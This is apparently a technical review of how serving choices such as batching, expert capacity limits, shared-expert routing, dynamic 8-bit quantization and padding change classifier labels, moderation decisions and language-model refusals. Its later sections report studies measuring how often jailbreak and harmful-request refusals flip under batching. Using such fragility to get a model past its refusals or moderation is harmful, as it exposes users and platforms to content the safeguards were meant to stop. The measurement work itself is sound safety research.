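An operator can add an expert limit to an existing model without retraining it, so you can't tell from a model's name whether a service drops tokens. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, March 2025) proposed such a limit for models whose experts sit on different GPUs. These models often run without a limit, and a layer then can't finish until its busiest expert does. In OLMoE, a small open model, the busiest expert received more than seven times the average load.

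The proposed limit is a multiple of the average load, as in the formula for B_e. It applies separately on each device, so a request competes only with others whose tokens are on the same GPU. On OLMoE, He and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which tokens to drop. With the limit equal to the average load, first-come dropping cut the mean score on eight benchmarks from 64.0 to 51.8. Dropping the tokens with the lowest router scores cut it only to 61.1, and with the limit doubled the score stayed at 64.0.

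The researchers call score-based dropping stable because shuffling the requests doesn't change which tokens are dropped. Whether a token is dropped still depends on what the other requests contain. If an expert has two places, a token that scores 0.6 gets one when the other two tokens score 0.5 and 0.4, but is dropped when they score 0.8 and 0.7.

Another version lets tokens use less busy experts on the same GPU, so the rest of the batch can affect which experts a token gains as well as which it loses. With this version, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct ran 1.85 times as fast, and its average benchmark score rose slightly, from 74.3 to 74.5. Like the aggregate figures that operators monitor, this average can hide changes in individual answers.

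For a model that reads images as well as text, the researchers also tried dropping image tokens before text tokens. With this rule, the model scored 1,346.5 on one perception test, compared with 1,358.1 without a limit and 1,248.4 when all tokens competed equally. If requests from different users shared a GPU under this rule, one user's text tokens could take places from another user's image tokens.

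### Routing that uses the batch on purpose

Other methods save time by making the requests in a batch use the same experts. Once an expert's weights are loaded, processing another token takes little extra time. In a model that uses 8 of 128 experts per token, a batch of 16 would need about 82 different experts on average if routing were uniform.

*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces that number in two stages. The system first selects a few of the highest-ranked experts for each token, regardless of what else is in the batch. It then pools the selected experts and, following each token's own ranking, adds experts from the pool until the token has the usual number.

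In a small example, each token keeps one expert and may add a second. The router gives the user's token scores of 0.5 for expert A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The experts' outputs for this token are 1, 2 and −1. The layer rescales the selected experts' scores to add up to 1, then uses them as weights.

| Expert kept for the other request | Experts used for the user's token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none, because the user's request runs alone | A | 1.00 |
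| B | A and B | 1.38 |
| C | A and C | 0.43 |

Ordinary routing would always use experts A and B and give 1.38. Here, only expert A is guaranteed in every batch, and the result varies between batches.

Oncescu and colleagues report that, at a batch size of 16, the method reduces the time spent in the expert layers by 39% for Qwen3-30B and 15% for Qwen3-235B, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. They also tested how much the shared experts contribute. The table gives Qwen3-235B's accuracy, in percent, when each token kept only three experts of its own.

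| Benchmark | Three experts only | Three plus shared experts | Ordinary routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 17.5 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 43.8 | 66.3 | 68.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 5.7 | 63.4 | 68.5 |

A request that runs alone has no other requests to share experts with, so at this setting it would get the three-expert version of the model. An operator could avoid that by using ordinary routing for small batches. Sharing also makes less difference when each token keeps more experts. With six, the AIME24 score was 82.8 without sharing and 83.6 with it.

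*XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) selects the shared set of experts by adding up each expert's router scores across all the tokens in the batch and keeping the experts with the highest totals, up to a fixed number. Each token then uses its best experts within that set. A preliminary step can guarantee that every token keeps its own top expert.

Suppose this step has kept expert A for the user's token and the set has one place left. The user's token scores 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. If the other tokens add 0.2 to B and 0.9 to C, the totals are 0.5 for B and 1.1 for C, so the user's token gets C as its second expert even though its own score for B is higher. XShare counts another request's scores for every expert, whereas under the method of Oncescu and colleagues another request affects the result only through the few experts it keeps.

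XShare uses up to 30% fewer experts and increases output speed by up to 13% in ordinary batches, with an accuracy loss of at most 1%. Vankov and colleagues contrast it with Lynx, a 2024 method that removes the experts with the fewest tokens in the batch. They object that an expert used by few tokens can still be the top choice for those tokens. A request on an unusual subject would be especially likely to lose experts it needs, because the other requests are less likely to need the same ones.

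All these methods are proposals that researchers have tested on open models. An operator could adopt any of them without changing a model's weights.

### One scale for a whole batch

Quantization can let a single large number affect every request in a batch. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the software stores an activation *x* as a whole number *q* and a scale *s*:

q = round(x/s), and the model then uses s · q in place of x

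A common choice is to set *s* to the largest absolute value divided by 127, so that the largest number just fits. With dynamic quantization, the software calculates this scale while the model runs. If it uses the largest value across the whole batch, all the requests share one scale.

Suppose a user's request produces the activations 0.30, 0.52 and 1.00. The table shows the numbers the model uses instead, which depend on the largest value anywhere in the batch.

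| Largest value in the batch | Scale | 0.30 becomes | 0.52 becomes | 1.00 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 12.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 127 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the largest value in the batch is 127, one of the user's activations rounds to zero and the other two become equal. Rounding to the nearest step can change each number by up to half the scale *s*, or 0.5 in this batch. A score that adds up these activations with weights *w*ᵢ can therefore be wrong by as much as (*s*/2) · Σ|*w*ᵢ|. The errors may partly cancel, but the bound grows in proportion to the largest value in the batch.

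The scale depends on the content of the requests because another text of the same length can produce a different largest value. Only the largest value sets the scale, whereas in batch normalization with live statistics every value affects the mean. If the largest value comes from the user's own request, the other requests don't affect how the layer stores the user's numbers. Each quantized layer can have its own scale, so the largest value may come from different requests in different layers.

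Reduced precision doesn't by itself link the requests in a batch. Numbers in bf16 each carry their own exponent, so they need no common scale. Integer formats also avoid the link if the operator fixes the scale in advance, and Kasa and colleagues found that doing so removed the dependence between requests. A separate scale for each request would work too. Küchler and colleagues found that dynamic quantization links the entries of a batch in more than 200 public models.

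### Padding and position numbers

A long message can change how a model processes a short one in the same batch, even if no information passes between them. Many batched classifiers need all texts to have the same width, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. If it puts the padding on the left and numbers the positions by column, a text of *L* tokens in a batch of width *T* occupies positions *T* − *L* to *T* − 1. For example, a five-token comment occupies positions 0 to 4 when it runs alone, but positions 7 to 11 when it is batched with a 12-token comment.

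This matters in models such as GPT-2, which learn a separate list of numbers for each position and add it to the token at that position. The comment's words are the same in both batches, but the model receives different inputs, so the result would differ even in exact arithmetic.

This effect depends only on the length of the other message, so it is shape dependence. It changes the input as well as the rounding, so a wide margin protects against it less than against rounding errors.

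Kasa and colleagues prove that the width has no effect, in exact arithmetic, under five conditions:

- The model uses positions only in ways that stay the same when every position shifts by the same amount.
- A mask keeps the padding out of attention and out of any averaging over tokens.
- The classifier reads its scores from the same real token at every width.
- Any stored values from earlier tokens use the same position numbering.
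- No other operation depends on the column that a token occupies.

Relative positions meet the requirement on shifts because they depend only on the distance between tokens. The first and third words of the comment are two places apart whether they are at positions 0 and 2 or at 7 and 9. Rotary positions, which Qwen3 uses, have this property. The real tokens also keep the same positions at any width if the software numbers them from 0 and skips the padding, or if the padding is on the right.

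A classifier must also mask padding, even if it handles positions correctly. Suppose it averages one number from each of the comment's five tokens and gets 0.60. If it also includes seven padding tokens with values of zero, the average falls to 0.25. Reading the scores from the last column causes a similar error when the padding is on the right, because that column may hold padding instead of the comment's last token.

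Some serving engines, such as vLLM, join requests into one long sequence, so they don't need to pad each text to the length of the longest. The dummy tokens they add to reach a convenient batch size don't shift the positions of a request's tokens if the engine counts positions from the start of that request.

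## Experiments on text classifiers

The model and the server both affect how often these mechanisms change a decision. Kasa and colleagues measured this by training 180 small text classifiers and changing one serving setting at a time while keeping the model and text fixed.

### The classifiers and the comparisons

The 180 models cover every combination of four designs, three sizes, five datasets and three random seeds. Three of the datasets contain movie reviews, labelled with either two grades of sentiment (IMDb and SST-2) or five (SST-5). The other two contain news articles sorted by topic (AG News) and short messages sorted by emotion (Emotion). The models range from one layer to 12, the number in the smallest public version of GPT-2.

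The designs differ in how they turn a text into class scores:

- The discriminative BERT design reads the text and gives each class a score directly.
- A second BERT design predicts a hidden label word attached to the text.
- One GPT-2 design reads the text and predicts the label as the next token.
- The fully generative GPT-2 design reads the text once for each class, with that class's label in front, and adds up the log probabilities of all the text's tokens. The class that makes the text most probable wins.

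Kasa and colleagues kept only the 158 models whose accuracy was more than 1.15 times that of random guessing, because a classifier that gives every text the same label is perfectly stable but useless. This threshold is low. With two equally common classes, it is an accuracy of 57.5%.

The reference setup ran on a GPU at full precision (fp32) and padded every text to the same width. The researchers tested precision and batch size by comparing each result with that of the same text run alone. For changes within a batch, they used a fixed arrangement of a batch of the same size as the baseline. The table gives the share of labels that changed, averaged over the 158 models, and the highest share in any single comparison.

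| Setting changed | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Padded width | 10.3% | 67.1% |
| Numerical precision | 1.6% | 40.4% |
| Move from a full-precision GPU to an 8-bit CPU service | 1.5% | 38.6% |
| Batch size | 0.02% | 5.2% |
| Order of the whole test set | almost 0 | 0.1% |
| Row within the batch | 0 | 0 |
| Co-batched texts, at the same shape | 0 | 0 |

The averages hide large differences between models. Padded width had an effect only in the GPT-2 designs, so the median is zero. The zero for co-batched texts does not cover dynamic 8-bit quantization.

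### Batch size

At full precision, changing only the shape of the batch changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. No probability moved by as much as 0.001 percentage points, so a label could have changed only in an almost exact tie.

In bf16, the same kind of change moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between classes for a single text. Kasa and colleagues report that this text was in the group with the widest margins and kept its label. That would be impossible with two classes, because the top class starts with at least 50%, so it has no room to gain 56.7 points and would fall behind if it lost them. With five classes, the top class could fall from 95% to 38.3% and still win if the other four had about 15.4% each.

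Most bf16 label changes occurred where the top two classes were nearly tied. When their raw scores were less than 0.01 apart, 30.6% of labels changed, compared with 0.18% when the gap was at least 0.25. In one set of movie-review comparisons, all 375 predictions that changed label had a margin no more than twice the total variation, as the proof requires. But only 56.5% of the predictions that met this condition changed label.

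Batch size affected longer texts more. The researchers cut the same 256 IMDb reviews to lengths between 32 and 256 tokens, while keeping the padded width at 256, and compared the fully generative model's results at batch sizes of 1 and 32. In bf16, the largest difference in a raw score grew from 0.41 for the shortest texts to 1.53 for the longest, and the number of changed labels rose from two to seven. In fp32, no labels changed at any length. This fits the earlier bound for classifiers that sum a term for every token.

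The number of classes also matters. The same change of batch shape in bf16 altered two of 64 labels on SST-2, which has two classes, and four or five of 64 on SST-5, which has five. Yet the raw scores moved only about half as far on SST-5. When a model divides its probability among more classes, the top two are often closer together, so a smaller movement can reverse their order. The counts are too small to give reliable rates, but a moderation classifier with many overlapping categories could have the same problem.

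In a separate test of single texts, switching from fp32 to bf16 changed two of 192 GPT-2 labels, while switching to fp16 changed none. The fp16 format has ten mantissa bits, compared with seven in bf16, so it stores numbers more precisely.

### Padded width

Padded width had the largest effect, but only where left padding shifted the position numbers a model had learned. To separate the effect of padding side from that of position type, Kasa and colleagues also fine-tuned two newer models that use rotary positions: Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, and ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT.

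| Side of the padding | Learned positions | Rotary positions |
|---|---|---|
| Left | GPT-2: 35,591 of 176,778 labels changed (20.1%) | Qwen3: 0 of 29,463 |
| Right | both BERT designs: 0 of 176,778 | ModernBERT: 0 of 29,463 |

The researchers then tested the cause directly by training GPT-2 models that numbered only the real tokens. None of these models' 25,986 labels changed when the width changed. When the researchers switched the same models back to numbering by column, 5,769 labels (22%) changed. This second test matters because an experiment that failed to change the width would also have found no changes in the first test.

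The public GPT-2 model was even more sensitive, changing 40% of its labels when the padded width changed after fine-tuning on the same five datasets. Renumbering the positions at serving time, without retraining, reduced this to one label in 29,463. However, five of the 15 fine-tuned models then gave every text the same label. A drop in label changes is therefore weak evidence that a fix works unless the model also remains accurate.

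Confident predictions were less stable under changes of width than under rounding differences. When the top two raw scores were at least 4 apart (with two classes, a probability of about 98% or more for the higher-scoring class), changing the width altered 363 of 120,751 labels. Changing the precision or moving the model from GPU to CPU altered none in 3.65 million comparisons with gaps that wide.

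Static padding gives every text the maximum width, while dynamic padding uses the width of the longest text in the batch. Switching between the two at full precision changed 19 of 192 GPT-2 labels in batches of eight but, unexpectedly, only three in batches of 256. A large batch usually contains at least one long text, so the two methods give it nearly the same width.

Unmasked padding also had a large effect. Kasa and colleagues built a GPT-2 classifier that averaged over the padding as well as the text. When they moved the padding to the other side of the text, 28 of 64 labels changed.

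The 10.3% average is a poor guide to moderation in general because it combines models that the width affects strongly with models it doesn't affect at all. An operator can tell which kind they have by checking the padding and the position numbering.

### Co-batched texts

With floating-point arithmetic, the batch affected these classifiers' results only through its shape. Replacing the other texts while keeping that shape left the result bit-for-bit identical in all 1,080 such comparisons on a GPU and in all those on a CPU.

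Dynamic 8-bit quantization on a CPU gave a different result because all the texts in a batch shared one scale. Kasa and colleagues again replaced only the other texts in the batch and counted how many labels from the fully generative GPT-2 models changed.

| Batch size | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 8 of 384 (2.08%) |
| 64 | 10 of 384 (2.60%) |
| 256 | 14 of 384 (3.65%) |

The difference between the smallest and largest batches is only six labels, which is weak evidence for a trend, although an increase is plausible because a larger batch has more texts that could contain the largest value. The evidence that content matters at all is much stronger, because raw scores moved by up to 1.32 and stopped moving when the researchers fixed the scale in advance.

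BERT was far steadier, with at most one label in 192 changing at any batch size. On two Android phones, a BERT sentiment classifier labeled 64 texts, each in a batch with seven others. Replacing those seven changed the probabilities for all 64 texts, by at most 0.48 percentage points on the phones' processors, but no label changed. When the same model used a fixed scale, its outputs were identical bit for bit.

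In the fully generative models, switching from a fixed to a dynamic scale changed four of 192 labels even when each text ran alone. Comparing a fixed-scale service with a dynamic-scale one would therefore overstate the influence of other requests. The experiment with replaced texts avoids this problem because it uses a dynamic scale on both sides of the comparison.

The co-batched texts were ordinary examples from the datasets, so the rates describe accidental interference. A text designed to produce an extreme value might have a larger effect.

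### Stable labels and moving scores

As an earlier example showed, a comment's score can fall below a removal threshold while its top label stays the same. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests in its moderation guide that operators define multiple risk levels to adjust how aggressively they moderate. Each additional level adds another threshold that a score can cross.

Kasa and colleagues tested decisions of this kind with cutoffs chosen in the reference setup and then kept fixed. One rule acted on any score above a threshold. Another left the least certain 10% of texts undecided, as a moderation system might when it sends texts to a person. A third selected the highest-scoring 1% for each class, like a short queue for urgent review.

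| Setting changed | Threshold action changed | Choice to leave undecided changed | Top 1% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded width | 18.5% | 9.2% | 32.0% |
| Precision, from fp32 to bf16 | 3.1% | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| Batch size, from 32 to 8 | 0.0004% | 0 | 0.004% |

Changes in padding and precision altered all of these decisions more often than they altered the labels. Changing the batch size altered no labels in 799,620 comparisons, but it did alter about three threshold actions. Although that number is tiny, it shows that actions can change even when no labels do.

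A threshold can be less fragile than a label. In another test, the researchers compared a medium-sized GPT-2 classifier running in bf16 at a batch size of 32 with the same classifier running each text alone in fp32. Of 1,274 texts, 44 received a different label, but only 21 had scores that crossed a threshold of 0.8. The number of changes depends on how many scores lie close to the boundary and how far they move, so a cutoff set where scores are sparse will produce fewer changes than one set in a crowded range.

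Counting changed labels can also give the wrong impression of which model or which change is more disruptive. From the smallest models to the largest, the share of labels that changed when precision changed fell from 3.7% to 0.6%, but the scores moved more. Larger models were more confident, so their scores had to move further to change the label. For padding, the average score movement among texts that kept their label doubled, from 7.2 to 14.4 percentage points.

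The same problem appears when an operator compares two common changes to a service. One moves a fully generative classifier from a full-precision GPU to an 8-bit CPU service. The other switches from single texts to large batches with dynamic padding. On the same dataset, both changes altered the same share of labels, but the second moved the raw scores several times as far on average. Much of that movement was in confident predictions. Converting raw scores to probabilities compresses differences near 0 and 1, so even a large change in a raw score may barely alter a probability of 99%. An operator who ranks texts by raw score could still see the order change.

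Moving to the 8-bit service changed about 0.3% of labels for the discriminative BERT models, about 2% for each of the two middle designs, and 5.6% for the fully generative design. For one fully generative model, 39% of the labels changed. In a smaller check, switching devices without quantization changed none of 128 labels for either BERT or GPT-2, so quantization is probably the main cause of the changes.

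### How far the results apply to moderation

None of the five datasets tests a harm policy. Movie sentiment and news topics are often easier to judge than whether a joke counts as harassment, and most of the test texts had wide margins. Comments near a policy line would tend to have narrower margins, so rounding could change a larger share of those decisions, though Kasa and colleagues didn't measure this.

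The main models are also small and were trained only on the benchmark datasets. The experiments did not include instruction-tuned chat models that classify a comment from a written prompt, which is how Anthropic's guide recommends using Claude. They ran on one type of server GPU, one server CPU and two phones, but not in serving programs such as vLLM or SGLang. Other kernels could produce larger or smaller movements.

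The rates are averages over a planned set of experiments, with equal weight for each combination of model and setting. In real traffic, some combinations might occur rarely and others constantly. A rate of 1.6% for changes in precision, for instance, doesn't mean that 1.6% of a platform's moderation decisions are unstable, because an operator may choose the precision once and never change it.

The causes of label changes will probably carry over to other systems better than the measured rates. A BERT-style classifier running at full precision with padding on the right kept every label when the batch size or padded width changed. Reduced precision, a shared 8-bit scale and scoring that adds up every token each made label changes more likely. An operator can check these properties before measuring anything.

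### Many items in one prompt

Putting many comments into one prompt changes far more decisions than processing separate requests in the same server batch does. Anthropic bases its cost estimate for moderating a billion posts a month on a prompt that contains many comments.

When Xie and Alanwar regrouped the items, 11–22% of harm and grading decisions changed in models with 4–9 billion parameters, and 6–15% changed in models with 14–32 billion. Running the same prompts one at a time instead of in a GPU batch changed only 0.5–2.1% of the smaller models' decisions.

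A server batch normally changes only the rounding, whereas regrouping the items in a prompt changes the input itself. In the smaller models, Xie and Alanwar tested the effects of the other items' texts and the model's own earlier verdicts separately. Replacing only the texts changed 9–26% of decisions, and replacing only the verdicts changed 7–23%.

The researchers first noticed the effect in a moderation system for Chinese video comments that used a closed model. Judging 16 comments per request instead of one changed 9.2% of decisions on COLD and 10.7% on ToxiCN, two public test sets. Judging the same groups again changed only 1.7% and 1.5%.

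Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, had three Claude models judge about 100 proposed agent actions each, alone and in groups of ten. The individual and group verdicts agreed in 84–90% of cases. Yang didn't repeat identical prompts in this check, so ordinary variation may explain some of the disagreement.

Average accuracy can remain steady despite these changes. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, found that six of eight commercial models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt. *Judged in Company* also found only small changes in how well the models' ratings matched human labels. Steady average accuracy may be enough for a researcher estimating the share of abusive tweets, but not for someone whose comment is removed or kept depending on which others are in the batch.

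## Experiments on refusal by language models

Batch effects are harder to measure for refusals than for a classifier's labels, because a person or program has to interpret the chatbot's answer. Nearly all the published measurements come from Kadadekar, an independent researcher whose May 2026 paper combines four studies, A to D. Longer reports on the same studies, such as *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), come from a project called Banterhearts Research Lab.

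| Study | What changes between runs of the same prompt | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
| A | Batch size, on three models | Whether batching ever changes a safety label |
| B | Batch size, on 15 models | Whether the pattern in A is general |
| C | The kind of requests that share the batch | Whether the other requests' text matters |
| D | The kernels | Whether rounding causes the flips |

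The main experiments ran on vLLM with 16-bit weights. The temperature was always 0, so random sampling can't explain any of the changes.

### What counts as a safety flip

Each study compares a prompt's label when it runs alone with its label in a batch. In Studies B and C, each model answered 468 safety prompts: 100 openly harmful requests, 120 jailbreak attempts, 198 questions that test for social bias, and 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The safety labels therefore cover more than refusal, since fewer than half of these prompts test whether a model refuses a harmful request.

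As a control, the models also answered 485 multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning. If batching makes a model's answers less stable in general, the labels for these capability questions should change about as often as the safety labels. A higher rate of change in the safety labels would suggest that refusals and other safety behavior are especially fragile.

A program labels refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". It is quick and consistent, but it can count a change in wording as a change in decision.

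### Study A: three small models

Study A tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. A program formed each batch by sending between 2 and 32 requests to the server at the same moment. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%.

Requests that arrive together don't necessarily run in the same batch, so Kadadekar also sent prompts as a list in a single call. Safety labels then changed in 0.80% of comparisons, and the two methods agreed 99.4% of the time. But at flip rates of 0.51% and 0.80%, the methods would agree on about 98.7% of prompts even if they flipped completely different ones.

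One reviewer then read 63 candidate flips and found that only 17 (27%) were real changes in behavior. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. According to *Technical Report 138 v2*, the labeling program also missed refusals that contained a curly apostrophe, and this alone produced five false flips on one prompt.

Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) gives a flip rate of 0.6% before correction. The review lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%, or 27% of the original figure. The corrected rate is close to the 0.14% for capability labels, so most of the apparent difference between safety and capability disappears. The capability labels had no such review, but multiple-choice answers are easier for a program to score.

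The 0.16% figure is a rough estimate. No second reviewer checked the judgments, and someone else might distinguish partial refusals from compliance differently. The reviewer also read only the answers that the program had flagged, so the true rate could be higher if the program missed some real flips.

The lab later repeated the experiment with 187 prompts per model. Safety labels changed in 27 of 1,605 comparisons (1.68%) and capability labels in five of 1,200 (0.42%). Little can be inferred from these rates about ordinary prompts, because the lab had picked prompts that flipped in the first experiment or scored close to the boundary. Including prompts that had already flipped would also tend to reproduce the earlier difference between safety and capability.

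### Study B: fifteen models

Study B increased the number of models to 15, ranging from 360 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) gives the results for the first seven models and the eight the lab added later.

| Models | Safety labels changed | Capability labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| First seven | 0.63% | 0.47% |
| Eight added later | 0.85% | 1.09% |
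| All 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% |

The safety labels of the first seven models were slightly less stable than their capability labels, but the later models showed the opposite. Across all 15 models, the two kinds of label were almost equally stable, so the study does not support the idea that batching generally affects safety more than capability.

Even the difference in the first seven models depends on how the lab classified one test. TruthfulQA labels changed 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for jailbreak attempts and 0.3% for openly harmful requests. At those rates, TruthfulQA produced about 47 of the 104 safety flips from 11% of the safety prompts. The lab counts it as a safety test, but the appendix to Kadadekar's paper lists it under capability. Counting it as a capability test would reverse the result, with flip rates of about 0.4% for safety and 0.7% for capability. Jailbreak attempts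 and openly harmful requests together had a flip rate of about 0.6%.

Individual models differed much more than the averages did. Safety labels changed in 2.39% of comparisons for Microsoft's phi-2 and in none for TinyLlama. But a low rate doesn't always mean that a model's refusals are stable. SmolLM2-1.7B refused only 25 prompts when it processed each one alone, so it had few refusals that could change.

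The method developers used to train a model's safety behavior did not predict its flip rate (p = 0.942). An earlier analysis of seven models had found a significant difference between methods, but three of the four methods had only one model each, so the analysis could not separate the effect of a method from the peculiarities of a single model.

The share of a model's answers whose text changed at all was a better predictor of its safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is inevitable because a label can't change unless the text does. But a model with more text changes can still have fewer label changes. Batching changed 13.3% of StableLM-2-Zephyr's answers and 0.38% of its safety labels. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it changed 9.4% of answers and 0.98% of labels. An operator could use text changes to decide which models to test first, but would still need to test refusals directly.

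Larger batches did not change more answers. In the first seven models, the text of about 12% of answers differed from the lone run at batch sizes of both 2 and 32. This may be because a lone request often runs on a different kind of kernel from a batch of any size. If so, an evaluation that runs every prompt alone could give different results from even a lightly loaded server.

The automatic scorer assigned all of Study B's labels. If it made as many errors as in Study A, the overall safety flip rate would fall from 0.75% to about 0.2%, but nobody has reviewed Study B's flips by hand.

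### Study C: different requests in the same batch

Study C tested whether the kind of requests in a batch affects a model's answer to a safety prompt. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) describes the design in full. The lab ran the three models from Study A on a laptop GPU and gave each model the 468 safety prompts, first alone and then with four different sets of seven other requests. The table shows how many of the 1,404 labels changed from when the prompts were run alone.

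| Other requests in the batch | Changed to unsafe | Changed to safe |
|---|---|---|
| Seven harmless | 8 | 1 |
| Seven jailbreak attempts | 9 | 1 |
| Four harmless and three jailbreak attempts | 11 | 1 |
| Seven that models normally refuse | 8 | 3 |

Kadadekar reports no effect on the overall refusal rate. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 4.7 percentage points, and no model's rate moved by more than 1.1 points.

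The paper also reports that 28 of 31 flips were towards unsafe answers. That figure combines the first three rows of the table and leaves out the fourth, which is the most balanced. Including it gives 36 of 42.

The first of these two seemingly conflicting findings depends on how the lab analyzed the data. It calculated the 4.7-point figure as if the lone and batched runs used different prompts. When both runs use the same prompts, the standard test of whether a rate has changed is McNemar's test, which uses only the labels that changed and checks whether they split evenly between the two directions. For the batches with jailbreak attempts, a split at least as uneven as nine to one has a probability of 0.021 if both directions are equally likely.

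The lab ran McNemar's test separately for each model, but no comparison had more than six changed labels, too few for a clear result. It then combined the models and tested how the changed labels split by direction. The lab treated this as a separate question, but both tests assess whether the refusal rate changed. The study found no large effect, though the combined data suggest a small drop, which the lab's own paired estimates put between 0.4 and 0.8 points.

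Even this small drop is uncertain. Banterhearts Research Lab retracted the first version of its report for presenting a clean null result, and added the test of direction after seeing the data. The 31 flips are also not independent, because every batch is compared with the same lone run. According to the report's pairwise counts, six of the nine flips with harmless requests recurred with jailbreak attempts and six in the mixed batch, so the 31 flips come from at most 19 different combinations of model and prompt.

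The flips appeared between running a prompt alone and running it in a batch of eight, so they don't show that the text of the other requests matters. A better test is to compare batches where the other requests were harmless with batches where they were jailbreak attempts. Only seven of the 1,404 labels differed, with four less safe and three safer when the other requests were jailbreak attempts. In a separate test, batching jailbreak prompts with requests that models normally refuse changed only one of 240 labels, towards compliance.

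The main weakness of Study C is that the lab often couldn't tell which requests had run together. It confirmed the intended batch in only 2,466 of 11,151 cases (22.1%). If the other cases didn't run in their intended batches, they would dilute any real effect. The lab calculates that an effect of about 21 points would then appear as 4.7 points in the full data.

That is a worst case, because unconfirmed batches may still have formed, and longer response times suggest that many did. The smallest model's average request took 0.41 seconds alone and 0.83 seconds with seven harmless requests. The direct comparison of harmless and jailbreak batches also gives a tighter estimate than 21 points. If only 22.1% of the 1,404 prompts (about 310) ran in the intended batches, and all seven changed labels were among them, the rate would be about 2.3%. Study C therefore gives moderate evidence against a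 large effect of content in these models, but it can't exclude a small one.

Accounts of how the answers were scored also conflict. According to the appendix to Kadadekar's paper, the judge model mentioned earlier scored them. But the paper's limitations section and the full report both state that Study C used automatic pattern-matching for scoring, and the report adds that no judge model ran. So the judge probably played no part in these results.

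Study C's results are consistent with the finding by Kasa and colleagues that, in floating-point arithmetic, replacing the other texts in a batch had no effect when the batch kept its shape. Study C didn't hold the shape fixed. Its jailbreak prompts averaged 85.8 tokens and its harmless ones 58.5, and requests with longer answers would also stay in the batch for more steps. These differences could change the rounding even if the words themselves had no influence. The three models also didn't use mixture-of-experts routing or dynamic 8-bit quantization, so the content of other requests couldn't have affected the output through either mechanism. Different lengths are the most likely explanation for the seven changed labels.

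### Study D: changing only the kernels

Study D gives the strongest evidence about the cause of the flips. Kadadekar took 55 cases from Study A whose automatic label had changed and reran them on an H100 data-center GPU. Each prompt ran alone and in a reconstruction of its original batch, first with vLLM's standard kernels and then with its batch-invariant ones.

| Kernels | Labels changed | Texts changed |
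|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| Batch-invariant | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

Both rows used the same models, prompts and batches, so the difference comes from switching the kernels. With batch-invariant kernels, all 55 answers were identical whether the prompt was run alone or in the batch. Unchanged labels alone would not have shown this, because the automatic scorer is unreliable and might have given different answers the same label.

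The 40% flip rate with standard kernels comes from prompts that the lab selected for being unstable, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary prompts flip. Most of the flips also don't concern refusal. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) shows that of the 22 flips, ten came from questions about bias, eight from TruthfulQA and four from jailbreak attempts. Human reviewers in Study A found that many automatically detected flips were only changes of wording, and Banterhearts does not claim that all 22 were real changes in behavior.

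The other 33 candidates did not flip again on the H100, even with standard kernels. A different GPU and software setup can round differently, so a prompt close to the boundary on one machine may be stable on another, and vice versa. An operator who tests only known unstable prompts could therefore miss others that flip on their own hardware.

Batch-invariant kernels made the answers consistent, but not necessarily safe or correct. Of the 55 cases, 19 received the lowest score both alone and in the batch.

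### Flips towards refusal and towards compliance

The studies had conflicting results on whether batching makes models more or less likely to refuse. In Study B, 159 flips were from compliance to refusal and 81 were the other way. In Study C, most flips were towards unsafe answers.

Studies B and C disagree about the direction of the flips even for the three models that both tested, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. In Study B, these models had 36 flips towards safe answers and seven towards unsafe ones. In Study C, they had six towards safe answers and 36 towards unsafe ones over all four kinds of batch. The prompt sets had the same makeup, but Study B ran on a server GPU and Study C on a laptop.

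A few prompts near the boundary could produce this reversal. Suppose a model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply with one prompt. On one GPU, it refuses when the prompt runs alone and complies at all five larger batch sizes, which adds five flips towards compliance. On another GPU with slightly different rounding, it complies when the prompt runs alone and refuses at the larger sizes, which adds five flips towards refusal. Every comparison uses the lone run as its reference, so rounding in that run can determine the direction of several flips.

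Study D partly supports this explanation. On the H100, only 15 of the 22 flips went in the same direction as in Study A. In Study A, 26 of the 44 flips left after the apostrophe correction were towards unsafe answers, a split that could easily arise by chance. The four studies show that a model's flips can go mostly in one direction on a particular system, which is a reason to test the hardware and software that will serve users. They don't show that batching generally weakens refusals.

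### Larger models and independent replication

Banterhearts Research Lab also tested three models with between 7 and 15 billion parameters, which are not among the 15 in Study B's main results. Their safety labels changed in 0.26% to 0.47% of comparisons. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate fell steadily as the models grew:

| Parameters | Safety labels changed | Approximate flips in 2,340 comparisons |
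|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.98% | 23 |
| 3 billion | 0.68% | 16 |
| 7.6 billion | 0.47% | 11 |
| 14.8 billion | 0.30% | 7 |

This trend is plausible, since larger models may decide more confidently whether to refuse. But the counts are small, and the same prompt can appear in up to five of the flips. The lab also lost the raw data when its cloud session disconnected, so nobody can check whether the flips were real changes in behavior.

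No one appears to have repeated the four studies on still larger models or on mixture-of-experts models, and no independent group appears to have repeated any of them. The studies also don't fully replicate one another, because they share models, prompts and scoring programs, and Study D's candidates come from Study A. The results for small models may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, in which a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert.

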